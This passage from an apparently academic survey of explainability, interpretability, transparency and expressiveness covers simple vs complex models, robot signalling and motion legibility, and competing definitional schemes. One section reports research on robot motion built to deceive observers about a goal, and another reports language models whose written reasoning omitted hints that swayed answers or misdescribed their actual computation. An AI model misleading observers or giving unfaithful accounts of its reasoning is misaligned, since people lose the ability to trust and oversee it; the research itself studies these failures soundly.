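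Expressiveness in Gambhir and colleagues' sense cannot account for the gap between trees and networks either, because both can represent every rule on yes-or-no features. Compactness is a better explanation. Barceló and colleagues show that a network can reproduce any logical circuit without becoming much larger than the circuit, so a fairly small network can encode a very hard puzzle. A tree for the same rule may be astronomically large. Questions about a tree can be answered quickly relative to its size, so that speed would be useful here only if the tree could be stored.

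Some of the hard cases are also less serious in practice. Counting is hard for scorecards only if the point values can be very large or finely graded. It is quick if they are small whole numbers, such as the single-digit points a lender might award, and a good approximation is quick for any point values. Neither is true of neural networks, at least on standard assumptions.

Barceló and colleagues also compare shallow networks with deep ones. For a restricted class of networks, and assuming that certain levels of difficulty are distinct, they show that the minimum-change question is easier for networks with 3*t* + 3 layers than for those with 9*t* + 27, for any whole number *t* from 1 upwards. When *t* is 1, this compares 6 layers with 36. The result supports the belief that depth makes networks harder to interpret, but it does not show that a network with 12 layers is harder to interpret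 than one with 6.

They do not claim to have found the right notion of interpretability, and they acknowledge that their analysis covers worst cases and that most definitions refer to people. Replacing "earlier default" with "X2", as on the coded card, leaves every entry in the table unchanged, but an applicant can no longer tell what the reason for her refusal means. A computer can also find the smallest sufficient reason on a 400-line card almost at once, even if no one can understand the card. The results are better evidence of how easily a tool can produce an explanation than of whether a person can assign meaning to a model's parts.

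### When a simple model is enough

A more expressive model is useful only if the task needs the extra range. If the bank uses a card with one point for each loan and a threshold of 1, it makes the wrong decision only about people who have both loans. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, 25% of decisions are wrong, and no other two-line card can do better. If only 2% of applicants have both loans, the same card is wrong for only 2% of applicants, so the limits on what it can represent hardly matter.

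Extra expressiveness can also harm a model's predictions on new data. Gambhir and colleagues describe an extreme case, a look-up table of past data, which fits those data perfectly but has no predictive power for anything new. An expressive model that fits chance patterns in its training data too closely has a milder form of the same problem.

People disagree about how often real tasks need complicated models. Robnik-Šikonja writes that in many cases decision trees and rules perform worse than black boxes or are not applicable. Rudin denies that accuracy generally requires complexity when the data consist of meaningful features. One of Rudin's main examples is the three-rule model that predicts re-arrest as well as COMPAS. It was produced by CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the list of if-then rules with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for length. If the penalty is one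 percentage point per rule, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than one percentage point. CORELS can also prove that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower sum. The proof covers only rule lists and the training data, so a neural network could still perform better. The comparison with COMPAS is more relevant to whether accuracy requires complexity, but matching one commercial tool is a lower standard than matching the best possible model.

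Semenova, Rudin and Parr offer a more general reason to expect simple models to do well. Many different models often predict about equally well on the same data, even when they rely on different features. *Properties of Explanations* calls this the Rashomon effect. If the set of nearly equal models is large, it is likely to include a simple one. This is plausible for lending, because repayment is affected by illness and redundancy, which no application form records in advance, so fine distinctions between applicants may not improve predictions much. It is less plausible for photographs, because a single pixel means little, so a short rule about a few pixels is unlikely to recognise a tumour. The argument shows only that a good simple model is likely to exist, so a lender still has to build one and test it.

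Most people stayed in the same class after SCHUFA's recent switch to a simpler score. This does not establish that the simpler score works well, because agreement between the old and new scores does not show how well either predicts who will repay.

Sometimes an expressive model helps people find a simple one. According to Gambhir and colleagues, physicists commonly "distil" complicated programs for classifying particle collisions into fast, interpretable ones. The Large Hadron Collider's trigger system needs such programs because it must decide very quickly which collisions to record. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe distillation as inferring an approximate, explainable substitute from the original model's inputs and outputs. Duch describes an older method of this kind, TREPAN, which builds a decision tree by querying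 a trained network. He reports that it works better than other methods that learn from examples, and attributes this to the network's ability to label any case the algorithm submits.

In distillation, a simple model serves as the explanation of a complicated one. The kind of simple model chosen is therefore the explanation language, and it limits how faithful the explanation can be. If a network has learned to approve people with exactly one loan, a two-line card must disagree with it about at least one of the four kinds of applicant, however many times the card's designer queries the network. A tree with two questions on each path can match the network on all four.

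## Systems that express their own states and reasons

A robot can show people what it is doing while it does it, by moving in a certain way, switching on a light or talking, whereas somebody has to print a points card or write a letter about it. Roboticists call this expressiveness, and in this sense it is a property of a system's behaviour. *Mobile Service Robot State Revealing through Expressive Lights* (Baraka and Veloso, 2018) defines expression as "externalizing hidden information of an agent". By that definition, a robot that wags a tail to seem friendly expresses something only if the wagging corresponds to some state inside it, and an onlooker usually cannot tell whether it does.

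### Lights on a service robot

Baraka and Veloso worked with CoBot, a robot that escorts visitors and carries objects around a multi-storey building. CoBot cannot operate a lift, so to take something from the seventh floor to the third, it has to ask a person to help it into the lift and then ask again to find out when it has reached the right floor. Speech and on-screen messages work badly because a spoken request is over in seconds and a screen is readable only from close by. Someone at the far end of a corridor may not know whether a stationary robot is waiting for help or has broken down.

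Lights stay on and are visible from a distance. A programmable light strip can display a vast number of patterns, but most would mean nothing to a passer-by. Baraka and Veloso therefore restrict the strip to a small set of signal shapes with adjustable settings, and look for animations that people can understand without training. This reduces what the robot can display but makes its signals easier to understand. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Enhancing human understanding of a mobile robot's state and actions*, Baraka, Rosenthal and Veloso (2016) tested three animations in three scenarios each. Their results suggest that lights help people judge from afar what a robot is doing when the surroundings offer few clues.

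CoBot's lights work like a car's brake lights, which come on because the driver has pressed the brake. A program maps the robot's recorded state directly to an animation, so the lights are faithful as long as the record and the mapping are correct. Much expressive behaviour is more like a car's indicator, which the driver turns on to announce a turn that may never happen.

### Showing what a robot cannot do

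A robot that fails may give few clues about what it was trying to do. If it grips a heavy cup and then stops, an onlooker may think its software has crashed. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, looked for movements that convey both the intended task and the obstacle. Wallkötter and colleagues class this work, like Baraka and Veloso's, as research on explainability.

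Kwon and colleagues' program calculates an "attempt", in which the robot's hand stays where it got stuck and the rest of its body moves. The program picks a collision-free movement that imitates success well without being jerky. The result depends on how imitation of success is measured, and they compared three measures on a simulated robot.

- *Copy how the joints would have turned.* With the heavy cup, this made the elbow go down, which does not look like lifting.
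- *Copy where the elbow and shoulder would have gone.* This worked for the cup. But when the task was to push a shelf that would not budge, the robot swung to the left, because its elbow would have moved inwards as the arm stretched out.
- *Make the other body parts do what the hand would have done.* The elbow rises above the heavy cup, and the robot's body moves towards the shelf. This measure also gave clear movements for a locked cabinet, a locked door handle and a shelf that would not slide sideways.

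The first two measures stay closer to the robot's real movements, and the third is closer to mime. The mime was easier to read.

In the main experiment, 120 Americans watched videos of the five tasks. Half saw the robot perform its attempt three times. The other half saw it repeat the failing action three times, as earlier systems had done to signal a failure. When asked to rank four possible goals, 95% of the people who saw the attempts chose the right one, compared with 60% of the others. The improvement was largest for the two shelf tasks, probably because a robot that reaches for a cup already looks as if it is about to lift it.

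The cause of the failure was harder to recognise. The correct cause's average rank improved from 3.02 to 1.98, where 1 is best. This result is better than it sounds because another option, that the robot was not strong enough, also fits what people saw. However, only 12 people saw each version of each task. The method also works only when something stops the hand from moving further, so it cannot show that the robot failed to grip an object or did not notice it. The program takes the point of failure as given, so a robot whose sensors wrongly reported a locked door would mime a locked door just as convincingly.

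### Legible and predictable motion

Besides completing their tasks, robots need to let people know what they are about to do. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Motion is *legible* if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the goal from the first part of the path. It is *predictable* if it follows the path that an observer who knows the goal would expect.

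Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare legible and predictable robot motion to handwriting. People write legibly for others but more quickly in a diary, where their friends would be surprised to find careful handwriting. Reaching straight for the only object on a table is both legible and predictable, but when several goals are possible, the most legible motion can differ from the most predictable one.

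Suppose a robot's hand is 25 cm from each of two cups, which stand 14 cm apart, and the robot has to reach the right-hand one. The hand could go straight to it, or it could move 7 cm to the right, until it is directly in front of the cup, and then 24 cm forwards. The second path is 31 cm long, so it is less predictable to anyone who expects robots to take the shortest route.

To work out which path is more legible, Dragan and Srinivasa model an observer who also expects efficient movement. For each cup, the observer adds the distance the hand has already travelled to the shortest remaining distance to the cup, then subtracts the shortest distance from the start to the cup. The result is the detour the robot would have made if it were going to that cup. A cup becomes exponentially less likely as its detour grows. If each extra centimetre divides the likelihood by about 2.7, and both cups were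 equally likely at the start, the observer's beliefs after 5 cm are as follows:

| First 5 cm of movement | Detour if going to the right-hand cup | Detour if going to the left-hand cup | Probability of the right-hand cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the right-hand cup | 0 cm | 0.96 cm | 72% |
| Sideways to the right | 4.08 cm | 6.83 cm | 94% |

The exact percentages depend on how strongly the observer is assumed to dislike detours, but the sideways start is more legible whatever the assumption. Researchers score a whole path by averaging the probability of the true goal over the movement, with more weight on the beginning, because recognizing the goal only at the end is of little use to a person working beside the robot.

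The table also shows that neither cup fits the movement well after the sideways start, since even the right-hand one requires a detour of 4 cm. The calculation doesn't account for this because it only compares the two cups with each other. A real observer might conclude that the robot is malfunctioning or has some other goal. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found such an effect in experiments with untrained people. Exaggerating the movement up to a certain limit made the goal clearer, but beyond that limit the movement became confusing and people were less confident that they knew what the robot intended. Their program therefore restricts how far a path may stray from the expected one.

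So legibility conflicts with predictability in the example, but a path that is too unpredictable also stops being legible. Later researchers still have to decide how much exaggeration to allow. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises a recent method, Legibility Diffuser, because someone has to tune the amount by hand and because the method ignores how ambiguous the surroundings are. A robot facing a single cup, for example, does not need to take a detour. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends making motion more predictable as uncertainty increases, and having the robot give way or ask for clarification when movement alone cannot resolve an ambiguity.

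### Clear signals about the wrong goal

The same model of an observer can help a robot mislead people. In the example with the cups, a hand that starts by moving 5 cm to the left makes the left-hand cup seem 94% likely to be the goal, even if the robot then takes the right-hand one. In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) produced such movements with a program that minimised the observer's probability for the true goal instead of maximising it.

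In an initial study, six untrained people and a professional animator drew deceptive paths for a simple character on a screen. The untrained people exaggerated the movement towards the wrong goal in 67% of cases and kept the goal ambiguous for as long as possible in only about 5%. The model accounts for this preference, because exaggeration makes an observer confident of the wrong goal, while ambiguity leaves her beliefs near 50–50.

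In later tests, the program's paths deceived people almost as well as the animator's. The decoy worked better than the ambiguous path, but it was no longer the best strategy when the robot had to deceive the same person repeatedly. Deception could also reduce trust, especially when people thought it was intentional, although some people explained the behaviour away because they did not believe a robot could deceive anyone on purpose.

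A decoy path is expressive and easy to understand, but it conveys something false. Legibility in the original sense requires the observer to infer the *correct* goal, but the programmer supplies that goal and the observer sees only the movement. Until the hand changes direction, she cannot distinguish a legible reach for one cup from a deceptive reach for the other. This matters because people respond well to motion that seems clear. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites studies in which legible motion improved people's trust, comfort and sense of safety. Research on deception can also help protect people, since a robot that can calculate how misleading a path is can avoid misleading them by accident.

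### Short and detailed explanations

Robots can also put what they are doing into words. In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI*, Nair, Rossi and Rossi recruited 85 people for an online experiment on how much a robot should explain, and when. Participants watched four videos of robots handling cloths, with no captions, short captions ("Placing the cloth"), or more detailed ones ("Placing the cloth on the left side"), depending on their group. Two other groups saw captions only as alerts to events such as a failure or a change of plan.

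Participants then ordered clips from each video and answered questions about what the robot intended and what they had expected it to do. The two tasks together gave a score from 0 to 8. Nair and colleagues excluded participants who failed the control questions. They report that this left 58 people, although the group sizes they list add up to 59.

| Captions | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
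| None | 21 | 6.63 |
| Short, throughout | 10 | 7.19 |
| Detailed, throughout | 14 | 5.75 |
| Short, as alerts only | 8 | 5.95 |
| Detailed, as alerts only | 6 | 6.73 |

Nair and colleagues take these preliminary results to suggest that a short explanation is enough to improve transparency, but the evidence is very weak. None of the differences they tested was statistically significant, and the tests in their tables compare videos rather than kinds of caption. People without captions already scored 6.63 out of 8, so there was little room for improvement.

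They also suggest that detailed alerts may help when a robot's behaviour is hard to follow, as in a video where the cloth comes unfolded and the robot hands it to a person. For that video, people with detailed alerts averaged 7.08 and people with no captions averaged 7.00.

The captions also describe the robot's actions without giving the reasons for them. "Placing the cloth on the left side" may help someone remember the order of events, but it does not explain why the cloth belongs there. The experiment is therefore mostly about description, and someone could do well in it without learning anything about how the robot chooses its actions.

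### Measuring how transparent a robot seems

Researchers who study robots often use "transparency" to mean that people can tell what a robot is doing (legibility), why it is doing it (explainability) and what it will do next (predictability). This is a broader notion than openness to inspection, because a robot can be transparent in this sense even if its code is secret.

Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, developed a questionnaire to measure robots' transparency, with 1,223 participants and versions in English, German and Italian. They began with 64 statements about four aspects of transparency, including "meta-understanding", which was whether a person can form a mental model of how the robot functions. They then used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer similarly, to reduce these to 26 statements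 in three groups, called illegibility, explainability and predictability. The remaining statements about meta-understanding fell into the same group as those about legibility. Angelopoulos and colleagues infer that people find an action legible when it lets them work out the robot's internal state, such as its goal.

A single factor fitted the answers poorly in all three languages, though it should have fitted well if people used all these words for one impression. This is some evidence that people without training in robotics distinguish the three aspects, even though their answers on the three were correlated. A peer reviewer objected that most statements about illegibility were negatively worded, so they might group together only because of how people respond to negative sentences. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a model that sorted the statements by wording alone, and it also fitted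 poorly.

The questionnaire measures *perceived* transparency, and participants judged robots only online. Someone watching a robot's hand move decisively towards the wrong cup might rate the robot as clear until the last moment. A high score therefore needs to be checked against the robot's actual goals before it counts as evidence of faithfulness.

### When a language model describes its own reasoning

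Language models can produce fluent explanations on almost any subject, including their own answers. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) see promise in using these models to help robots explain their behaviour in real time. They also warn that such explanations can be convincing but wrong, either because they contain made-up information or because they do not reflect the model's internal reasoning. Their position paper does not test these claims, but experiments on language models support the warning.

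In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used graphs of internal features and interventions on those features, much like the interventions researchers use to label a network's parts. They found two parallel calculations. One estimated the sum, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit must be 5. Together they produced 95. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

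That description is correct arithmetic and leads to 95, so nobody could have discovered the mismatch by checking the answer or rereading the text. It is a good justification of the answer but a poor account of how the model computed it. The model probably learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, whereas its own way of adding developed during training and isn't described in textbooks. CoBot's lights take their input from the robot's recorded state, but a language model's description need not be based on the computation that produced its answer.

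The finding concerns one model and one simple task. It also relies on the researchers' labels for internal features, and graphs of this kind leave part of a model's computation unexplained.

Another Anthropic experiment from 2025 examined only the outputs of two "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, they checked whether the written steps mentioned the hint. Claude's did so about 25% of the time and R1's about 39%. On average, the unfaithful accounts, which left out the hint, were longer than those that mentioned it.

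This test can detect only one kind of omission, and written steps that mention a hint may still misdescribe how the model used it. Models can also answer many multiple-choice questions without writing out any steps. On problems too hard to solve that way, a model may have to rely more on its written steps, which might then reveal more about how it reached its answer. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages should not be applied to current models.

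## Explainability and the schemes that relate it to the other terms

A language model that describes the schoolbook method of addition explains clearly how to add, but doesn't explain how it reached its own answer. Whether this description makes the model explainable depends on whether an explanation has to be true of the model's own computation and whether anyone has to understand it.

*Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) addresses people who write software requirements and often do not know exactly what customers want when they demand explainability. A non-functional requirement is a quality a system should have, such as security, rather than a task it should perform. The researchers' long-term aim was a standard procedure for certifying systems as explainable, which needs a definition that someone can check a system against.

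### One definition, part by part

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) reproduces the definition in two steps. An explanation is information that makes any representative of a target group understand some aspect of a matter, once that person has processed the information in a given context. A system is explainable if some means can produce such an explanation for that group in that context. The parts of the definition might be as follows for the applicant whom the lender refused at 0 points.

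| Part of the definition | The refused applicant |
|---|---|
| System | The lender's points card, data feed, letter template and staff |
| Means | The program that writes the refusal letter, or a loan officer |
| Context | She reads the letter at home, with no time limit |
| Matter to explain | The refusal |
| Aspect | Which entry on her file decided it |
| Target group | Refused applicants without training in credit scoring |
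| Representative | Someone with the knowledge and reading ability typical of that group |
| Information | The earlier default cost her four points, and without it she would have had 4 and passed |

Changing one row can change whether the system counts as explainable. If she wants to know why the lender penalizes defaults so heavily, the same letter doesn't answer her question. In that respect, the system is explainable only if somebody, perhaps a manager, can answer her. A claim that a system is "explainable" is therefore incomplete unless it names the aspect being explained and the group that needs the explanation.

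Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, present a closely related version of the definition and give reasons for most of these parts. The means can be the system itself, another system or a human expert, so a manual written by engineers counts. They call a system self-explainable if it is its own means. The consumer group that worked out the lender's rule from test applications was also a means, and it made the card explainable to the public without the lender's help. This definition is broader than the working definition used so far, which covers only the system and tools attached to it.

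Someone or something must be able to produce an explanation; it isn't enough that one could exist in theory. But the ability to produce an explanation doesn't guarantee that anyone receives it. Bohlender and Köhl write that a group's access to explanations intuitively makes a system explainable, yet their formal wording mentions only the ability to produce them. A lender whose loan officers know the card by heart but may not discuss it with customers would satisfy that wording, even though applicants would get no explanation.

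Bohlender and Köhl's main example is a car's navigation system that routes the car off the motorway and back on at the next junction because it has received a message about an accident. The log of traffic messages contains this information, but an average driver can't read it, whereas a symbol on the map might be enough. They therefore distinguish information from its representation. An engineer may be able to use the log as an explanation even though the driver can't, just as a clerk can use "X2 = 1" but an applicant needs "earlier default".

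Although a representation can be inaccurate, information in their sense cannot be false. A letter that attributes the decision to the applicant's address when the default was the actual reason is therefore not an explanation, even if she finds it convincing. For the same reason, the language model's description of its own addition is not an explanation of how the model reached 95.

Köhl's definition also requires that the information make a representative applicant understand; otherwise it is not an explanation for her group. The empty explanations that raised people's trust in a recommender system would not qualify, and a lender cannot know that its letter qualifies until it has tested the letter on applicants. By contrast, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher accept a list of every weight in a network as an explanation even if nobody can follow it. Chazette's later definition, which Leue and colleagues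 also reproduce, is more lenient than Köhl's because the information only has to contribute to understanding. A letter that told the applicant her total but not what lowered it might qualify under Chazette's definition.

The representative and the word "understand" both leave room for abuse or confusion. Bohlender and Köhl point out that a spoken explanation is useless to a deaf driver, and that whether it still counts depends on whether a typical member of the group has to be able to hear. A lender that describes its target group as "people familiar with credit scoring" could pass with a letter that most applicants cannot follow. Bohlender and Köhl also admit that "understand" is vague, and they leave each field to specify it. The six abilities that Speith and colleagues later proposed are one way to do so. For the lender, understanding might mean that an applicant can spot a default that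 isn't hers.

Filling in the parts is most of the work of writing a requirement. *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements* describes a sentence template for this by Köhl and colleagues that accounts for the target group and the context. A lender's version might read: "A refused applicant, reading the letter at home, can identify the entry that decided her case."

### Schemes that start from understanding

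This definition ties explainability to a group's understanding but does not mention transparency or interpretability. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues relate all four. They consider understandability the most essential concept in the field and say it depends on both the model and the person. In their scheme, a model is transparent if it is understandable without outside help.

They treat interpretability as a *passive* feature, the level at which a model makes sense to an observer, and add that people also call this feature transparency. Explainability is *active*. It covers any action or procedure by which a model clarifies its internal functions, and for a given audience it consists of the details or reasons that make the model's functioning clear. On this view, the card is interpretable on its own, while a letter explaining it to the applicant belongs to explainability.

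But Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also define interpretability as the *ability to explain* or to give meaning in understandable terms, which sounds active. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021), in *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, criticise them for using both definitions. A network that makes no sense to an observer but comes with a good explanation tool is uninterpretable on the passive definition and arguably interpretable on the active one.

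Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, also start from understanding but use a different term for it. They define explainability as the user's understanding of a system's logic, while interpretability and transparency describe what helps produce that understanding. They use the following notation.

- *L* is the learning algorithm, including what it has learned from data.
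- *R*, *F* and *T* are the records it learned from, the features in those records, and the targets it has to predict.
- *I*, the interpretation, takes all of these and returns a representation of the logic in *L*.
- *E*, the explanation, is the user's understanding of *L* by way of *I*, which they write as *E* = *I*(*L*(*R* × *F*, *T*)).

An interpretation *I* is *explicit* if the intended user can understand it immediately, and *faithful* to the degree that its logic resembles that of the algorithm *L*. A system is transparent only if the link between *I* and *L* is both explicit and faithful, so that the two are practically identical.

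The lender's card is explicit and faithful when printed with plain labels, and therefore transparent. If the labels are codes, it is still faithful but no longer explicit to an applicant. The consumer group's rule, "approve if stable job and no earlier default", is explicit and gets every decision right, but it leaves out the address and does not add points. Rosenfeld and Richardson would call it interpretable but not transparent, as they do anything that a secondary tool supplies. A letter saying that refusals protect customers from debt would be a *justification*, which gives reasons to accept a decision but need not relate to how the system made it.

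Rosenfeld and Richardson say that two users may reach different explanations from the same interpretation, but the formula has no term for the user. As written, it would always give an expert and a novice the same *E*. The definition of Köhl and colleagues avoids this problem.

They also use the word "intertwined", but to describe five decisions they want designers to consider together: why a system needs explanations, who receives them, what they contain, when they appear and how to evaluate them. These decisions can depend on one another even if the five properties do not.

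### Giving information and making sense of it

Verhagen and colleagues, who study teams of people and robots, try to distinguish what the system does from what the person gains. They classify four terms as active or passive, and as objective or subjective. A property is active if it consists of sharing information to increase a user's knowledge, and passive if it reflects the knowledge the user has. It is objective if it does not depend on the user's state of mind, and subjective if it does. By these definitions, transparency and explainability are active and objective, while interpretability and understandability are passive and subjective.

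Only two of the four possible combinations occur, so the second contrast divides the terms exactly as the first does. Transparency differs from explainability as *disclosing* differs from *clarifying*. A rescue robot that announces "We should search through the kitchen" discloses a decision. If it adds that its sensors show two trapped people there, it clarifies the decision by relating it to something else. Disclosure answers "what" questions, and clarification answers "how" and "why" questions.

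The passive terms differ in how much the person has to work out alone. Suppose the robot discloses that it will save all the children first. Its human partner may conclude that there are many children in the area, when the real reason is a norm that children are the most vulnerable. The partner can interpret the goal by giving it a meaning, but that meaning may be wrong. Once the robot states the norm, the partner knows how it is connected to the goal, and the goal is understandable.

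This gives a sequence of three classes of system. Transparency can turn an *incomprehensible* system into an *interpretable* one, and explainability can turn an interpretable system into an *understandable* one. For the lender's applicant, "Your score was 0 and you needed 2" would make the system interpretable, and adding "because an earlier default lowered your score by four points" would make it understandable. Verhagen and colleagues expect that people can overrule a system that is only interpretable, for example by sending the robot to the basement instead. They expect people to need an understandable system to contest a decision, predict the next one or trace its cause. If they are right, a lender that states only the score leaves the applicant badly placed to appeal. They offer these as claims to test, and sketch a simulated rescue that would pause at random moments so that people could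 answer questions such as which room the robot will search next.

Verhagen and colleagues object that what Rosenfeld and Richardson call "explainability" is really understandability, and that what they call "interpretability" is really explainability. Much of this dispute is about labels. Both groups hold that a system or tool supplies something through which a person comes to understand, but Rosenfeld and Richardson use "explainability" for the person's understanding, while Verhagen and colleagues use it for what the system or tool supplies.

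Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, also uses two ideas from knowledge management research to separate deriving meaning from something (*sense-reading*) and conveying meaning to someone else (*sense-giving*). In this scheme, interpretability is how far an observer can arrive at a meaningful understanding of something, while explainability is the ability to put together an account that is "intended" to help people understand what happened, and to pass it on to them.

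Interpretation then happens both when an explanation is given and when it is received. An analyst at the lender reads the card and the applicant's file, picks out the default and writes the letter. The applicant reads the letter using what she already knows, and may take it to mean something the analyst did not intend. Zhong therefore distinguishes the interpretability of data, of a model and of an explanation. For example, the analyst may find the data clear even if the applicant finds the letter obscure. Interpreting and explaining are roles that people and procedures play, and Zhong does not use them to sort systems into "interpretable" and "explainable" ones.

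Explainability in this sense is easier to achieve than in Köhl's, because the account only has to be "intended" to help. A carefully written letter meets the definition even if no applicant understands it. Zhong accepts that giving sense does not guarantee that anyone reads it successfully, and treats the recipient's understanding as a separate question for experiments.

Zhong's larger purpose is to describe how any explanation method produces its explanations. The General Framework for Generating Explanations (GFGE) records each claim with its source, assumptions and limitations. Suppose the applicant asks what she could do to get the loan, and a tool finds that she would be approved without the default. The search may be fully traceable, but there may be no evidence that she can get a genuine default removed. Zhong would mark that part of the answer as unresolved. GFGE can reveal such gaps,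 but Zhong acknowledges that fitting a method into the framework does not show that the resulting explanation is correct or useful.

### Reasoning from what a person can see

The schemes above often leave unclear how a person gets from information to understanding. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, include this step in their definition of explainability as the process of deriving understanding by *reasoning* about *transparent insights* into a system, given the *background knowledge* of the person who receives them. They compare this to seeing an object fall off a table. Everyone can see it fall, but how well a person understands the fall depends on how much physics she knows.

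A small decision tree is both transparent and explainable to someone who can follow its branches and knows what its features mean. As the tree grows, its branches remain visible, but many people can no longer reason about them. A program can help by searching the tree for a similar case with a different outcome and reporting only the difference. With a 400-line card, a program could likewise show the applicant that changing the default alone would have changed the result.

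A person can see and follow even a small model without understanding it. Sokol and Flach argue that repeating a procedure does not imply understanding it. For example, an applicant can add up the points on a card with coded labels without understanding the score. Sokol and Flach also cite a finding by Bell and colleagues that people without technical training who were shown a decision tree wrongly assumed the feature at the top was the most important.

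The scheme is less useful for telling the remaining terms apart. Sokol and Flach put transparency, interpretability and understandability, along with six other words, into a single group of properties that allow a system to convey information. They set explainability apart because it leads to understanding. In one place they also make transparency depend on size, calling linear models transparent "given a reasonable number of features". However, their example of the growing tree works best if size affects only the reasoning.

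### Three systems compared

Suppose the applicant faces one of three systems. The first is the three-line card, which the lender gives her with plain labels. The second is a large neural network whose code and parameters the lender has published without explanation. The third is a network the lender keeps secret, but she receives a list, produced by a post-hoc tool, of how much each feature counted. The verdicts below apply each scheme's definitions to these cases, with the applicant as the audience.

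| Scheme | Points card | Published network | Closed network with post-hoc explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Transparent, needs no explainer | Not transparent, and nothing yet explains it | Not transparent, but explainable if the list is accurate and clear to her |
| Rosenfeld and Richardson | Transparent and interpretable; explainable once she understands it | Its parameters are faithful but not explicit, so not transparent | Interpretable but not transparent; explainable as far as the list helps her understand the network |
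| Verhagen and colleagues | Transparent and interpretable; a letter could make it understandable | Transparent, but she cannot interpret it | Understandable as regards the reasons on the list |
| Sokol and Flach | Transparent; explainable if she knows the terms and can reason with them | A black box because of its complexity; not explainable to her | A black box with a readable insight into it; explainable if she can reason from the list |
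| Zhong | Interpretable to her, and the lender can build an account from it | Barely interpretable to her; explainable only if somebody can build an account | Its result is explainable; whether she can interpret the account is a separate question |

All five schemes rank the card above the published network for this applicant, but they differ on whether the card is explainable if nobody says anything about it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues require an action, and Verhagen and colleagues require someone to clarify how the disclosed elements are related. Sokol and Flach let the applicant do the reasoning herself, while Rosenfeld and Richardson consider only whether she eventually understands.

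The schemes disagree about whether the published network is transparent. Verhagen and colleagues define transparency as disclosure, so publishing everything is enough to make the network transparent. But then no class in their scheme properly fits it, because they describe incomprehensible systems as ones whose elements nobody has disclosed or clarified. Under the schemes of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues and of Rosenfeld and Richardson, the network isn't transparent, because the applicant can't follow it.

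Porcedda (2023), in *Interpretability Is Not Explainability*, ties interpretability even more closely to disclosure by giving any fully accessible system the maximum score of 1. Explainability is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: the interpretability of the system, the completeness of the explanations and their understandability to the user. The published network would score 1 for interpretability, so any difficulty in explaining it would lower only the other two scores. Porcedda also proposes a formula for combining explanations, under which two that score 0.5 each give a total of 0.75 and a further explanation can never lower the total. This is hard to reconcile with the apartment experiments, in which people who saw a model's eight weights predicted its outputs less accurately than people who saw none.

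The oddest result is that the closed network can rank above the published one on the scheme of Verhagen and colleagues, because the applicant receives a reason for the decision and can act on it. Someone who cares about outside scrutiny would rank the published network higher, because an auditor could test it, attach explanation tools to it and check their output more thoroughly than if the lender kept the network secret.

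Suppose the tool's list wrongly gives the address as the reason for the decision, when the network reacted to the default. The table assumed a correct list, and the schemes differ in how they treat a wrong one. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues associate explainability with an interface that is an accurate proxy for the decision maker, so the system would no longer count as explainable. Rosenfeld and Richardson would record low faithfulness and might accept the list only as a justification. Verhagen and colleagues set no separate condition for faithfulness, although by information about causes they presumably mean correct information. Sokol and Flach warn that post-hoc tools can be unfaithful, but their definition does not specify how faithful an insight has to be. Zhong would record the tool's assumptions and leave its accuracy to a separate evaluation. Bohlender and Köhl give the clearest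 answer, because they do not count a list that misrepresents the decision as an explanation.

### Where expressiveness fits

None of the five schemes defines expressiveness alongside the other properties. Zhong uses the word for the range of explanation methods that GFGE can describe, so it applies to the framework rather than to a model, an explanation language or a system's behaviour. Verhagen and colleagues give the example of a rescue robot that speaks. A designer has to decide what the robot is able to say, but Verhagen and colleagues start their definitions from what it discloses.

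Barredo Arrieta and colleagues come closest to expressiveness with another term, comprehensibility, which they define as the ability of a learning algorithm to represent what it has learned in a form people can understand. They trace the term to Michalski, who wanted results to resemble the descriptions a human expert might produce. The definition concerns the form of a representation but does not cover which rules that form can state.

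The idea fits more easily into Bohlender and Köhl's scheme because it separates information from its representation. A representation must carry at least the information needed for understanding, and they note that information theory sets a lower limit on its size. For example, if the 16 possible rules on two yes-or-no features are equally likely, a message that identifies the right one needs at least four yes-or-no symbols on average, whatever language it is in. If a language can't distinguish two of the rules, no one can use it to explain which of them a bank uses.

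The bank that approves people with exactly one of two loans shows why the omission matters. Its Shapley values are correct but do not reveal the rule. Rosenfeld and Richardson's scheme would count this as a lack of faithfulness, as it would a careless calculation. The bank could correct a careless calculation by running the tool again, but here it would have to change the language of the explanation, for instance by writing the rule out in a sentence.

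## Whether each property needs the others

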